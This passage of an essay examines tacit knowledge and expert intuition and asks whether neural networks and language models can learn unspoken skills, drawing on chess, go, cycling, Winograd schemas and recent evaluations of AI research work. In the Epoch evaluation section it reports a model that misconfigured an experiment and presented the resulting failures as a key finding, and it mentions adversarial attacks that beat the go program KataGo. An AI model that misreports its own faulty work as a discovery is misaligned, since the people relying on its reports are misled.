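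Gobet and Simon later extended the theory with "templates", which are large chunks with a fixed core and slots for details that vary. Gobet and Chassy describe CHREST, a program based on the extended theory, which learned its chunks and templates by moving a simulated eye over positions from master games. The eye rested on each spot for 272 milliseconds on average, compared with 260 for human masters. A variant called CHUMP linked patterns to moves. When its chunks led to different moves, it chose partly by counting how many led to each one, which is one possible answer to the brothers' question about selection.

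CHUMP played weakly, which Gobet and Chassy blame on its inability to look ahead. Its small stock of knowledge may have mattered more, because neural networks (programs whose behaviour comes from numerical connection strengths adjusted on examples) have since reached grandmaster strength in blitz without looking ahead. These programs show that computation can produce quick, wordless recognition, though none of them proves that a master's brain works the same way.

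### When a fast judgement deserves trust

Outside chess, too, fast judgement often comes with some reasoning. Klein and his colleagues studied commanders of firefighting crews, expecting them to compare two options before acting. As Kahneman and Klein report, the commanders usually thought of only one. They imagined carrying it out, changed it if they foresaw a problem, and considered another option only if they could not fix the problem.

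Kahneman spent much of his career documenting bad intuitions and Klein good ones, yet they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must contain valid cues, which are signs reliably connected with what is happening or about to happen. The expert must also have had enough practice and feedback to learn them. A burning building probably gives some sign before it collapses, and an experienced fire commander has been to many fires. A share trader is worse off, because if public information could predict a share's future price, the current price would already reflect it. Political experts fail for a similar reason. Philip Tetlock found that their long-term forecasts were no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers.

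Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe broad agreement since the 1990s that expertise develops only under specifiable conditions. It can also vary between tasks within a profession. Kahneman and Klein mention auditors who are good at checking accounts receivable but may be much worse at spotting fraud. Even good conditions do not guarantee good judgement. World-class grandmasters took on average four times as long as necessary to win the chess ending of king and queen against king and rook, which textbooks treat as elementary.

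Confidence is a poor guide to which intuitions are sound. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who was often right about which patients on a ward would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and because he did not wash his hands, he was infecting them. His intuitions may have felt to him as a good nurse's feel to her. The experience of simply seeing what is wrong is therefore weak evidence of how the judgement arose, or even of whether it is skilled.

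Kahneman and Klein add that valid cues must be specifiable "at least in principle", even if the expert cannot name them. If they are right, a nurse's skill depends on regularities that another person or system could learn. Dreyfus's case against written lists of facts does not rule out such learning.

### Do concepts guide skilled action?

The philosopher John McDowell accepted much of Dreyfus's description of skill but argued that skill still involves reason. He held that what mature human beings perceive and do is always in a form they could think about. For example, someone who sees a shade of colour they have no word for can still remember it and make judgements about "that shade". McDowell thought that people draw on their capacity for concepts even when they act without reflecting or silently talking to themselves.

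Dreyfus called McDowell's view that thinking is always at work in skilled action the "Myth of the Mental". In *Response to McDowell* (2007), he describes how people leaving a room adjust their hands to the shape of a doorknob without seeing it *as* a doorknob. He also recalls a grandmaster who said that under extreme time pressure his arm sometimes made a move before he had taken in the position. Dreyfus thought McDowell had confused having a capacity with using it. People can stop and reflect on what they are doing, but that does not mean they are always using this ability. In *The Return of the Myth of the Mental* (2007), Dreyfus added that experts who monitor themselves perform competently at best. He thought McDowell could not explain this drop if the same kind of thinking had been present all along.

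Dreyfus and McDowell argued over Chuck Knoblauch, a baseball player who developed trouble throwing. Dreyfus blamed the trouble on thinking about the throws. McDowell replied that even when Knoblauch was playing well, he knew he was throwing to first base to get a runner out. In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the reviewer of *Mind, Reason, and Being-in-the-World*, a collection of essays on the debate, finds this reply too easy. A player may know why he is throwing without knowing what made him throw at exactly that moment and in that way.

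The same critic complains that the debate had little contact with research on experts. Barbara Montero, a philosopher and former ballet dancer, was the only contributor to challenge Dreyfus's factual claims directly. She notes that Knoblauch never said thinking was his problem. In her experience, dancers deliberate about how to respond to the music and may whisper instructions to themselves, such as "stretch-lift-whoosh". They find that performing automatically makes a dance less lively. The critic adds that research has found that highly experienced pilots analyse situations more than less experienced ones do.

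Experts' own reports cannot settle whether they judge without rules or reasoning. Many cricket batsmen are convinced that they keep their eye on the ball, but experiments show that they do not. If batsmen can be wrong about where they are looking, grandmasters and dancers can be wrong about whether they are thinking.

Montero went further in a paper with Cory Evans, an expert at very fast chess. They argued that chess experts consciously follow rules, including highly specific ones about where to put a rook in a particular opening, and can always justify their moves. In *Concepts without intuition lose the game*, Gobet (2012) argues that they and Dreyfus both go too far. He thinks chess players combine intuition with deliberate search, and the experiments on fast chess support him.

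Christensen, Sutton and McIlwain (2016), in *Cognition in Skilled Action*, propose that thinking contributes to almost all skilled action. In their theory, automatic processes handle much of the detail, while deliberate control handles strategy and does more as the task gets harder. A mountain biker might choose a line down the slope while balancing largely automatically. Christensen and Bicknell, in *Cognitive control, intentions, and problem solving in skill learning*, followed a learner through major changes of technique and equipment. They concluded that the rider's adjustments were too large to be automatic, and too quick and complex for thinking as classical theories of skill describe it. Dreyfus contrasts detached calculation with thoughtless absorption, which leaves little room for such quick thinking.

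### Is knowing how a kind of knowing that?

A related dispute is whether skill consists of knowing facts. In the 1940s the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that it does not. *Three Views on Expertise* (Gobet, 2017) quotes Ryle's example of a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule and maxim he can think of. The opponent can recite them all but still plays stupidly. Ryle also argued that if every intelligent act required considering a fact first, then considering that fact intelligently would require considering another, and so on without end. Dreyfus's regress argument about rules has the same structure.

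Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in *Knowing How* (2001) that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. They argued from grammar that to know *where* to find milk is to know, of some place, that one can find milk there. Likewise, to know *how* to ride a bicycle is to know, of some way of riding, that it is a way for oneself to ride. A person who watches a cyclist and thinks "that is a way I could ride" does not yet have the skill, so they added that the rider must think of the way in a practical manner. They answered Ryle's regress by denying that people have to consider a fact in order to use it. Someone can open a door because they know that turning the knob opens it, without pausing to think so. On this view, the person in Dreyfus's doorway may be using factual knowledge.

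Critics have objected that thinking of something "in a practical manner" may just mean being able to do it, in which case the ability is the explanation. The grammar is also less clear in other languages. Gobet reports Christopher Winch's observation that English "know how" can mean either that people can do something or that they can explain how to do it, while German has separate expressions for the two.

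Neither answer would settle what a machine can do. If Stanley and Williamson are right, a cyclist knows a fact, but she may be able to express it only by riding and saying "like this", in which case a programmer could not write it into a program. If Ryle is right, skill is not a stock of facts, but a machine might still have it.

### Skill without representations

Dreyfus's boldest claim about the expert's mind is that skills do not depend on representations, internal states that stand for things in the world. He held that people store skills as dispositions to respond to situations. But he modelled these dispositions with simulated neural networks, which run on digital computers. In his reply to McDowell, he also sided with "actor-critic" models of the brain. In an actor-critic program, one part chooses actions while another learns to predict how well things will go, and the difference between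 prediction and result is used to correct both. Dreyfus thought that the brain similarly compares a performance with how things went in the past, and uses consciousness only if something is going wrong.

A brain that makes such comparisons must keep some trace of the past. Whether that trace counts as a representation depends partly on how strictly one defines the word, and Dreyfus could reasonably say that it is nothing like a sentence or a rule. But a step-by-step procedure can still make the comparison. An expert's judgement may therefore come from a process that a computer could reproduce, even if she consults no rules and cannot explain it.

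## If a skill cannot be put into words, can a machine still learn it?

Most cyclists cannot explain how they stay upright. Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher, used cycling as one of his main examples of tacit knowledge. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), he wrote that a person may have no idea how they keep their balance, or an entirely wrong idea, and still "go on cycling or swimming merrily".

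Physics can explain it. A bicycle that leans to one side will fall unless it also turns towards that side. Gravity tips it further over in proportion to *g* sin θ, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 metres per second squared) and θ is the angle of lean. The turn tends to throw it upright in proportion to (*v*²/*r*) cos θ, where *v* is the speed and *r* is the radius of the turn. Leaving aside small effects such as the spin of the wheels, the two cancel when

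*r* = *v*² / (*g* tan θ)

At 5 metres per second, a rider leaning at 5° must turn with a radius of about 29 metres. If she leans at 10° instead, the radius falls to about 14 metres. If she keeps to 5° but doubles her speed, it rises to about 117 metres.

A rider who keeps her balance obeys this equation, at least on average, whether or not she has heard of it. So her inability to state a rule does not show that there is no rule. Polanyi accepted that people might find out how cyclists balance, and claimed only that one can ride without having found out. He also described an experiment in which psychologists showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon anticipated the shock when they saw one of those syllables, but when asked to identify those syllables, they named the wrong ones, although the psychologists knew the right ones.

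A procedure might still produce a skilled behaviour even if nobody could state a rule for it. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm had a program learn to ride a simulated bicycle. They gave it the angles of the handlebars and the frame and how fast these were changing, and penalised it whenever the bicycle fell over. The simulator used the laws of physics to calculate the bicycle's motion, but the learning program had no access to those laws. By trial and error it learned to keep the bicycle upright and then to ride towards a goal.

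Polanyi noticed that instructions alone never fully teach a skill. The pupil has to learn the rest by practising, and a pupil who succeeds discovers something the teacher was unable to say. The symbolic programs that Dreyfus criticised mostly could not practise, so programmers had to put everything into the instructions. A machine that learns can discover through practice some of what instructions leave out.

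### How a network learns

A neural network learns by changing numbers. Suppose engineers want one to learn steering from recordings of a good rider. The simplest version has a single connection, which multiplies the angle of lean by a number, the connection strength, to give the angle for the handlebars. With made-up figures, training goes like this:

1. The connection strength starts at 1.5. In one recording, the bicycle leans by 5° and the rider turns the handlebars by 10°. The network's output is 1.5 × 5 = 7.5°, which is 2.5° too small.
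2. The training program squares this difference to get a measure of the error, 6.25.
3. It calculates how the error would change if the strength changed slightly. The slope here is −2 × 2.5 × 5 = −25, so a larger strength would mean a smaller error.
4. It moves the strength a small step in that direction. With a step size of 0.01, the strength rises by 0.25 to 1.75. The output is now 8.75°, so the difference has halved.
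5. It repeats this with other recordings, many times over.

A useful network has thousands to many billions of connections, arranged in layers. "Hidden" units between the input and the output combine signals from the layer before, so the network can respond to combinations such as a steep lean at low speed. To adjust the connections deep inside the network, the training program uses back-propagation, which works backwards from the error at the output and calculates how much a small change in each connection would have altered that error.

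This procedure changes a connection strength only to reduce the error, whether or not the resulting number means anything to people. A single unit may respond to parts of several things that people name separately, and each of those things may be spread over hundreds of units. The computer follows only rules for multiplying and adding, so engineers can print out every number in a steering network without finding a rule such as "if the bicycle leans left, steer left".

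### Why the Dreyfus brothers welcomed networks, and what they doubted

Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus saw neural networks as a real alternative to symbolic AI. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), they traced the approach to Frank Rosenblatt, who built a learning machine called the perceptron in the 1950s. Rosenblatt thought it was easier to specify a physical system and see what it could do than to specify intelligent behaviour and then design a system to produce it. In 1969 Minsky and Papert proved that the simplest perceptrons, which had no hidden layers, needed an impractically large number of parts for some tasks, such as telling whether an image contained an odd or even number of lit points. Their proofs did not apply to networks with hidden layers, but research on networks nearly stopped anyway.

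The brothers thought symbolic AI had inherited from rationalist philosophy the assumption that behaving intelligently in some area requires a theory of it. Building a neural network did not require this assumption. The brothers suggested that a child who plays with liquids and solids every day for years may simply learn to recognise typical cases and respond to them, without any theory of liquids. They also discussed a network by Geoffrey Hinton that learned family relationships. A few of its hidden units roughly matched features that people would use, such as generation and nationality, but most had no such interpretation. One could invent a name for the set of inputs that activated a unit, but teaching the network one more example might change the set.

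They then raised an objection. A network has to generalise, which means giving the right response to new inputs of the same type as its examples, but the examples can fit more than one definition of the type. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 8 may continue with 16, by doubling, or with 14, by adding 2, then 4, then 6. If a network gives an unexpected answer, we can say either that it failed to generalise or that it was using a different definition of the type.

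According to the brothers, designers avoided this problem by restricting which generalisations a network could learn, so that with enough examples only the one the designer wanted would fit. But such a network would show only the intelligence its designer had built in for that context, and would lack the common sense to adapt to others. They thought a network might need the size and structure of a human brain to generalise as people do. To learn from its own experience, it would also have to share human needs and emotions and have a humanlike body that could be injured.

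The first part of the objection is correct. Many rules fit any set of examples, so a learner must favour some rules over others, and they may not be the ones we would choose. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) describes an image network that correctly labelled pictures of horses. Researchers found that it was labelling some of them by a watermark, which happened to be on the horse pictures in its training set. The network passed its test because the test pictures came from the same collection.

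However, the brothers were wrong about how designers would get good generalisations. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues took types of network that classified photographs well and trained them on photographs with random labels. The networks memorised almost all of the labels, so their design had not prevented them from learning nonsense. Yet the same designs, trained on correct labels, did well on new photographs. The designers' choice of structure and training method influenced this result, but it had not restricted the networks to the generalisation the designers wanted.

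### Go and chess

Board games are a good test of whether a network can go beyond what its designers know. Dreyfus expected computers to have only limited success at go and chess. Go is harder for a program that calculates, because a typical position offers about 250 legal moves, roughly eight times as many as in chess, and because players often explain a move by saying it has good shape.

In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one. One of its neural networks had learned to suggest plausible moves from about 30 million positions in human games. Another estimated who was winning, and the program used both to guide its search. In the second game it played a move that commentators at first thought was a mistake. AlphaGo put the chance that a human would play it at about one in 10,000.

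AlphaZero, which followed in 2017, used no human games. It began with the rules and played against itself, adjusting its network to predict which moves and positions led to wins. In a match of 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, then among the strongest conventional programs, it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with about 60 million for Stockfish. Its designers specified the rules, the goal and the structure of the network, but none of them could have supplied the judgement of positions that let it search so selectively.

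Both programs also combined a network with step-by-step search. In 1988 the Dreyfus brothers thought it was too early even to consider combining networks with symbolic methods, because neither had achieved enough. Schuering and Schmid (2024) argue in *What Can Computers Do Now?* that such hybrids are bringing AI closer to disproving Dreyfus's claims about what computers cannot do.

In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network to choose chess moves without searching through possible continuations. It was a transformer, the type of network used in language models, with 270 million connection strengths. Its training data were positions from 10 million games, which the chess engine Stockfish had scored. Against human players online it reached a blitz rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. However, Stockfish had used search to produce the scores, and the researchers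 let Stockfish choose moves in overwhelmingly won positions, where the network sometimes failed to make progress. A network without a search routine may also still look ahead. In the same year, Erik Jenner and colleagues found that another chess network represented moves it would make later in the game.

Later work on go gives the brothers' objection some support. Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a go program that plays far better than any human. It found a way to capture a large ring of KataGo's stones, which KataGo did not treat as in danger until too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method and won 14 games out of 15. KataGo's assessments of which groups were safe had apparently matched human judgement in ordinary games but not in these. Further training on such positions helped, but researchers still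 found new attacks that worked.

So a network can surpass every human player and still generalise in ways that no competent player would. It is much less clear that a humanlike body would fix this. People can see that the ring is in danger by counting its remaining free points, and being vulnerable to injury has no obvious part in that. The brothers could reply that go is a poor test because its rules define success, whereas in everyday life people have to judge what is appropriate. That is a fair reply, and it means the outcome depends on what happens when networks learn from human life and language.

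### Which tacit knowledge leaves something to learn from?

AlphaZero could play millions of games and learn the exact result of each. A machine learning a nurse's skill would have far fewer examples, and their outcomes are often unclear. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting an expert, valid cues and enough feedback, also apply to a machine that learns from experience.

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins classifies tacit knowledge by why it is unspoken. He calls it relational if people could describe it but have not done so, perhaps because nobody asked. Henry (2011), in *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties*, describes a doctor who is running late and doesn't notice that his patient is annoyed. The patient could have said so, or the doctor could have paid more attention. The cues that researchers drew out from the neonatal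 nurses are also relational.

Machines can learn much of what experts cannot put into words, and can sometimes help to make it explicit. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that language models can infer experts' unspoken knowledge from their decisions and explain it to novices. The same knowledge may then be tacit for the expert and explicit for the novice, which is why Soler and Zwart, in *Collins's Taxonomy of Tacit Knowledge* (2015), want claims that knowledge is tacit or explicit to specify for whom and when. But a description may predict an expert's decisions without capturing how the expert made them.

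Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the body, and cycling is the usual example. Collins points out that nobody can ride by working out Polanyi's version of the equation, but that a robot with much faster reactions might. He concludes that this part of cycling is "not quite so tacit after all". The philosopher Tim Thornton objects in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* that this confuses a task with a person's knowledge of it. A cyclist's knowledge doesn't become less tacit because someone has built a robot. Thornton is right about the cyclist, but a machine only needs to do the task, so it doesn't matter how she knows how to ride. The simulated bicycle shows that a machine can learn at least to balance.

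Collective tacit knowledge is the hardest to make explicit. Collins thinks people can acquire it only by becoming part of a social group. Balancing on a bicycle takes somatic tacit knowledge, but riding in traffic also requires a sense of what other road users expect, which differs between cities. A soldier can salute with the same movement every time, whereas a greeting has to suit the person and the occasion.

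In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) describe how Collins sent a few specialists in gravitational waves a paper that attacked the standard way of detecting them. One specialist said that the author, a physics professor, clearly knew how to write a scientific paper. None of them pursued it, partly because they did not know the author or the journal, and partly because the paper resembled the work of cranks who reject relativity. Collins and Thorne argue that scientists learn to make these judgements mainly by talking to one another in small, closed groups, which language models cannot join. They accept that a model might reach similar judgements from written sources, but think relying on statistics would rule out radical new ideas from the start.

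This argument is about what the models have access to. Collins and Thorne imagine placing a model among the physicists, to learn from their conversation as Collins did over 45 years. They say that it would still lack a general apprenticeship in physics, but Collins, who has a human body and brain, lacks that too. They describe letting models learn continually from speech as possible but dangerous, since nobody would control which conversations shaped them. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024), Collins had already written that networks come much closer to human socialisation than symbolic AI did, and might one day acquire an equivalent of a child's early upbringing.

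The social theorist Stephen Turner doubts that collective tacit knowledge exists. In *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, he argues that Collins confuses the collective with the social, and that explaining how people understand each other does not require shared knowledge of this sort. If so, a machine would still have to learn from dealings with many people, but there would be no separate knowledge belonging to the group for it to acquire.

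### Tacit knowledge inside a language model

Language models have revived an older question, whether a network can have tacit knowledge or merely behaves as if it did. Budding uses the philosopher Martin Davies's 1990 definition, under which a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if the rule is not written down inside it and describes an internal structure that helps cause its behaviour. Conforming to a rule is not enough, because a network that tells cats from dogs may conform both to "pointed ears mean a cat" and to "slit pupils mean a cat", and its answers alone may not reveal which feature it uses.

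Researchers have to intervene inside the network to find out. Budding describes an experiment in which Kevin Meng and colleagues found the connections in a language model that linked the Eiffel Tower with Paris, and changed them to link it with Berlin. The model then wrote that someone walking to the tower would pass the Brandenburg Gate. Changing one stored response would not have had that effect, so the altered structure evidently contributed to several related answers. Davies had denied that networks could meet his conditions. Budding finds the evidence that some language models do meet them convincing but preliminary. Budding also notes that philosophers disagree about whether to call such a structure knowledge, since a system might have it without grasping the concepts involved.

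*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (Cheng, 2026) presents a stronger conclusion, that no set of readable rules can completely describe a language model. Cheng argues that such a set would amount to an expert system, a program built from if–then rules that experts have supplied, and expert systems have proved much weaker than language models. The conclusion does not follow, because the weakness of the expert systems people managed to build doesn't show that a set of rules far too long for anyone to write would also be weaker.

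Cheng also thinks that some bodily skill is "impossible in principle to write down". Cheng's example is Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese *Zhuangzi*, whose every cut depends on the angle of his wrist, the force he applies and the width of the gap between the bones. Cheng argues that these vary continuously and depend on one another, whereas rules are discrete, and therefore rejects Collins's view that the physics of cycling is fully explicable. But the bicycle equation relates speed, lean and radius in one line, even though they also vary continuously and depend on one another.

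Cheng could reply that the equation is only a small part of cycling, and it may well be true that nobody could write out the rest as advice. But a skill that cannot be written as advice may still be computable. Cheng's main example of a skill beyond readable rules is a language model, which is a program running on digital computers. Its connection strengths are a long but finite list of numbers, each stored to a limited number of digits. Anyone can reproduce the model's abilities on another suitable computer by copying its files, without being able to interpret the numbers.

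## Do language models have the background understanding that was said to be missing?

Dreyfus expected programs without background understanding to misread ambiguous sentences, miss what matters in situations nobody had prepared them for, and lack common sense. Schuering and Schmid illustrate common sense with the unwritten rule that people don't check their phones during a job interview. Language models are large neural networks that companies train to predict text, and then usually train further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Nobody writes rules about interviews into them, so researchers have to test whether they fail in these ways.

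### Winograd schemas

One well-known test of common sense uses pairs of sentences called Winograd schemas, after the computer scientist Terry Winograd. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" refers to the councilmen. If "feared" becomes "advocated", "they" refers to the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both, so to work out who "they" are, a reader has to know something about what worries councils and what protesters might want.

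In 2012 Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed testing machines on a collection of such pairs. They looked for sentences that people would find easy but that a program could not solve by counting which words often occur together. A program that guessed would get half of them right.

The best program in a 2016 competition scored 58%. In 2019, OpenAI's language model GPT-2 scored 71%. Researchers got its answers by replacing the pronoun with each candidate in turn and taking the version the model gave the higher probability. GPT-3 reached about 88% in 2020, and Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues got 90% from another model by training it on thousands of similar problems. People score somewhat over 90%.

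Critics doubted that these scores measured common sense, because some schemas could be solved by word association. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People write about repairing roofs far more often than about repairing trees, so a program can answer correctly without understanding what happened. Paul Trichelair and colleagues found such associations in about one in seven of the standard sentences. The schemas had also been online for years, so they might have been in a model's training data. OpenAI found that nearly half might overlap with GPT-3's training text, though leaving those out lowered its score by less than three points. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues gave credit only when a model got both sentences of a pair right, and scores dropped considerably.

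Davis, Morgenstern and their colleagues concluded in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023) that models had beaten the test, but that this did not prove they had common sense. That seems right. But Bar-Hillel had predicted that a program could tell whether "pen" meant a playpen or a writing pen only by a trick that would fail on the next sentence. Models now handle ordinary ambiguities in text that nobody prepared for them, so his prediction was wrong, whatever one calls their method.

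Critics can also misjudge what a sentence tests. In *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) say that people effortlessly work out what "it" refers to in "The candle melted the plastic cup because it was too close", while models only guess. But if the candle is too close to the cup, the cup is also too close to the candle, so either answer is correct.

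### How attention weighs context

Language models use context through a calculation called attention, which researchers at Google put into its present form in 2017. The name is a metaphor. Shakeri (2026), in *The Metaphysics We Train*, gives the standard formula:

Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

*Q*, *K* and *V* stand for lists of numbers called queries, keys and values, and *d* is the length of each query and key. Take Bar-Hillel's sentence in the form "The toy box was in the pen." With made-up figures, and leaving out some of the words, the calculation for "pen" goes like this:

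1. The model represents each word as a list of numbers. It multiplies these by learned connection strengths to produce a query for "pen", and a key and a value for every word.
2. It multiplies the query by each key, number by number, and adds up the results. If the query for "pen" is (2, 0, 1, 1) and the key for "toy" is (2, 1, 0, 0), the score for "toy" is 4. Suppose that "box" scores 2 and "was" scores 0.
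3. It divides the scores by the square root of *d*, which stops them from growing too large when the lists are long. Here *d* is 4, so the scores become 2, 1 and 0.
4. The softmax step turns the scores into shares. It raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, giving 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and divides each result by their total. "Toy" gets 67%, "box" 24% and "was" 9%.
5. The model mixes the values in these proportions and adds the mixture to the numbers for "pen". If one number is 3 in the value for "toy" and 0 in the others, the matching number for "pen" rises by about 2. Later steps can use that change to treat the pen as a playpen.

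A model does this many times in parallel. Each parallel calculation, called a head, uses different connection strengths. Shakeri suggests that in a sentence about baseball, one head might link players with their roles while another links actions with objects. The model then repeats the process in successive layers, so a word's representation can already include some context when it affects other words.

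### Relevance within a text and beyond it

Attention needs no further rule to determine when it applies, and Shakeri accepts that it finds relevant features without the regress Dreyfus described. Dreyfus expected fixed procedures to choose badly in unforeseen situations, but with attention the programmer fixes only the form of the comparison. Training on far more examples than any programmer could consider determines what counts as a match. If someone mentions that a horse is wheezing near the goldenrod, a language model can connect this with allergies and a slow race, even though nobody gave it a list of factors that affect races.

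In the basic design, a language model compares each word with itself and every earlier word, so a text of 10,000 words requires about 50 million comparisons for each attention head in each layer. This is not much like the "zeroing in" that Dreyfus attributed to people. He thought a machine that examined everything would never finish, but a language model does finish because the text it examines is finite.

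However, somebody has usually chosen what goes into the text. A nurse who records an infant's temperature in a ward note and leaves out the colour of the curtains has already decided much of what is relevant. If the nurse did not record that the infant was feeding badly, a language model cannot learn this from the note, however it weights the words.

But a model can draw on more than the note. Its connection strengths carry information from training, such as that poor feeding can be an early sign of infection, and it can generate a question about how the infant is feeding. A model that works as an agent, taking actions such as searching files and running programs, also has to choose where to look next. So the problem of relevance remains, but as a question of how well the model chooses.

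A model answering a question about Saturday's races mostly avoids the other part of the frame problem, which is updating stored facts. It reads a text that mentions the jockey's quarrel and works out its answer from scratch, so it has no stored conclusions to revise. The problem returns when an agent works for days from its own notes, since some of them may be out of date.

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, think models avoid the related symbol grounding problem in much the same way. This is the problem of how symbols come to be about things in the world and not just about other symbols. They think models get around it, without solving it, by using text that people have already connected with the world through experience.

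They make this precise by comparing two sets of statements. For a person in situation *h*, *P*_human(*h*) contains what a well-informed person could conclude from reliable content, and *P*_AI(*h*) contains what the model's answer claims. The answer is sound if

*P*_AI(*h*) ⊆ *P*_human(*h*)

and any claim outside the human set is a hallucination. Ambiguity makes soundness harder to achieve. If one nurse is caring for an adult and another for a newborn, and both type the same question about a temperature of 38°C, a single answer is safe for both only if it keeps to claims that belong to both human sets.

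This definition would also count a true claim as a hallucination if even a well-informed person could not have drawn it from the content. It can therefore be used to measure how reliably a model passes on what people know, but not to test whether a model could go beyond it. But if models do depend on borrowed grounding, we would expect them to do worst where people have written down the least.

### Judgement in research work

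Much professional judgement is never written down, so it is a good place to look for background understanding. Epoch AI, an organisation that studies AI progress, tried six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026), graders judged the models' work by the criteria they would use for an employee. A score of 100% would have meant that Epoch could hand over the task. The best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. They may have met mainly the easier criteria, so this score does not mean they are two-thirds of the way to automation. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it.

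The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered graphic despite having many examples of Epoch's style, while a staff designer drew a simple chart. In a pilot experiment on other models, Astra set their output limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

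*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) again found that none of six models met the staff standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's general index of benchmarks. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and struggle to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

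The failure on every task is partly due to which tasks Epoch kept. Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. If Epoch removes each task that models master, models will always fail the tasks that remain.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, reached a much more favourable result. They measured how well models choose experiments and draw conclusions from them, which is part of what researchers call taste. They set eight problems in AI development, such as selecting training data. The tested model described each experiment, and a separate model, the same in every run, wrote the code, ran it and reported the results. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one specialised chip. Twenty-four human experts, at least two for each problem, worked with the same coding model and limits, but without AI help in designing experiments.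 The best human attempt at each problem became the standard.

Jaffe and Sherburn compared how much computing experts and models needed to reach the same score. If an expert takes 40 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, and the experts' runs cost $9,123. Opus 5.5 outperformed the best experts overall, but the size of its advantage is uncertain, mainly because results varied greatly between problems.

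The two studies used different standards. A researcher can find improvements faster than a colleague and still write a report that an editor would reject. The tasks also differed in how much feedback they gave. On TasteVal, a model could get a score after each experiment, whereas a designer has no comparable score for how cluttered a chart is.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much this mattered by withholding the scoring method on four problems. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four problems, chance could explain either drop. The comparison also put the models at a disadvantage, because the experts had access to the scores. Still, the result fits Kahneman and Klein's point about feedback.

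Jaffe and Sherburn also chose the problems themselves, so they did not measure whether models can pick one worth solving. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, came closer to measuring this when they asked models to judge 92 pairs of research proposals in AI safety. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human agreement and 50% for guessing. These figures measure agreement with researchers' preferences, not which proposals would have led to better results.

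Epoch and TasteVal both suggest that models are weak at judging what a result means. In the TasteVal runs that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much scores varied from one run to the next, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. Astra made a similar mistake when it took its own faulty setting for a discovery. These look like failures to see what matters, which Dreyfus predicted. But any supervisor could explain the experts' precaution to a student, so models' failure to take it is weak evidence that they lack something nobody can put into words.

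The models also resembled the experts in their lack of originality. Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model classify 540 of the models' official submissions, and it found none with a genuinely new component. The experts' submissions contained none either. Of these, 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined known parts, and 8% changed the structure of one.

Models have kept improving despite whatever they lack here. The TasteVal multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Progress looks slower when measured by the quality of the final result regardless of the computing used, with that measure doubling about every 15 months. If a permanent lack of background understanding explains Epoch's results, there should be little further progress of this kind on some of those tasks.

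### Relevance without care

Shakeri has updated Dreyfus's criticism, granting that the engineering has succeeded where Dreyfus doubted it would and asking what the machine is doing when it performs a task. Heidegger held that things matter to people because their lives are finite and they are concerned with how those lives go, a concern he called care. Shakeri argues that a language model has no death to face and nothing at stake, so it calculates relevance without anything being relevant *to* it.

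This argument may well be right about understanding. A nurse who sees an infant turn grey is alarmed, and producing a set of probabilities is not the same as being alarmed. But the absence of care limits performance only if it makes models fail at something.

Shakeri argues that systems without care cannot question their own objectives. A triage program set up to cut costs will deny treatment to expensive patients, and a recommendation program set up to increase engagement will promote outrage. People in such jobs often go along with the target too, but Shakeri thinks they can at least feel uneasy, and that this unease can make them stop.

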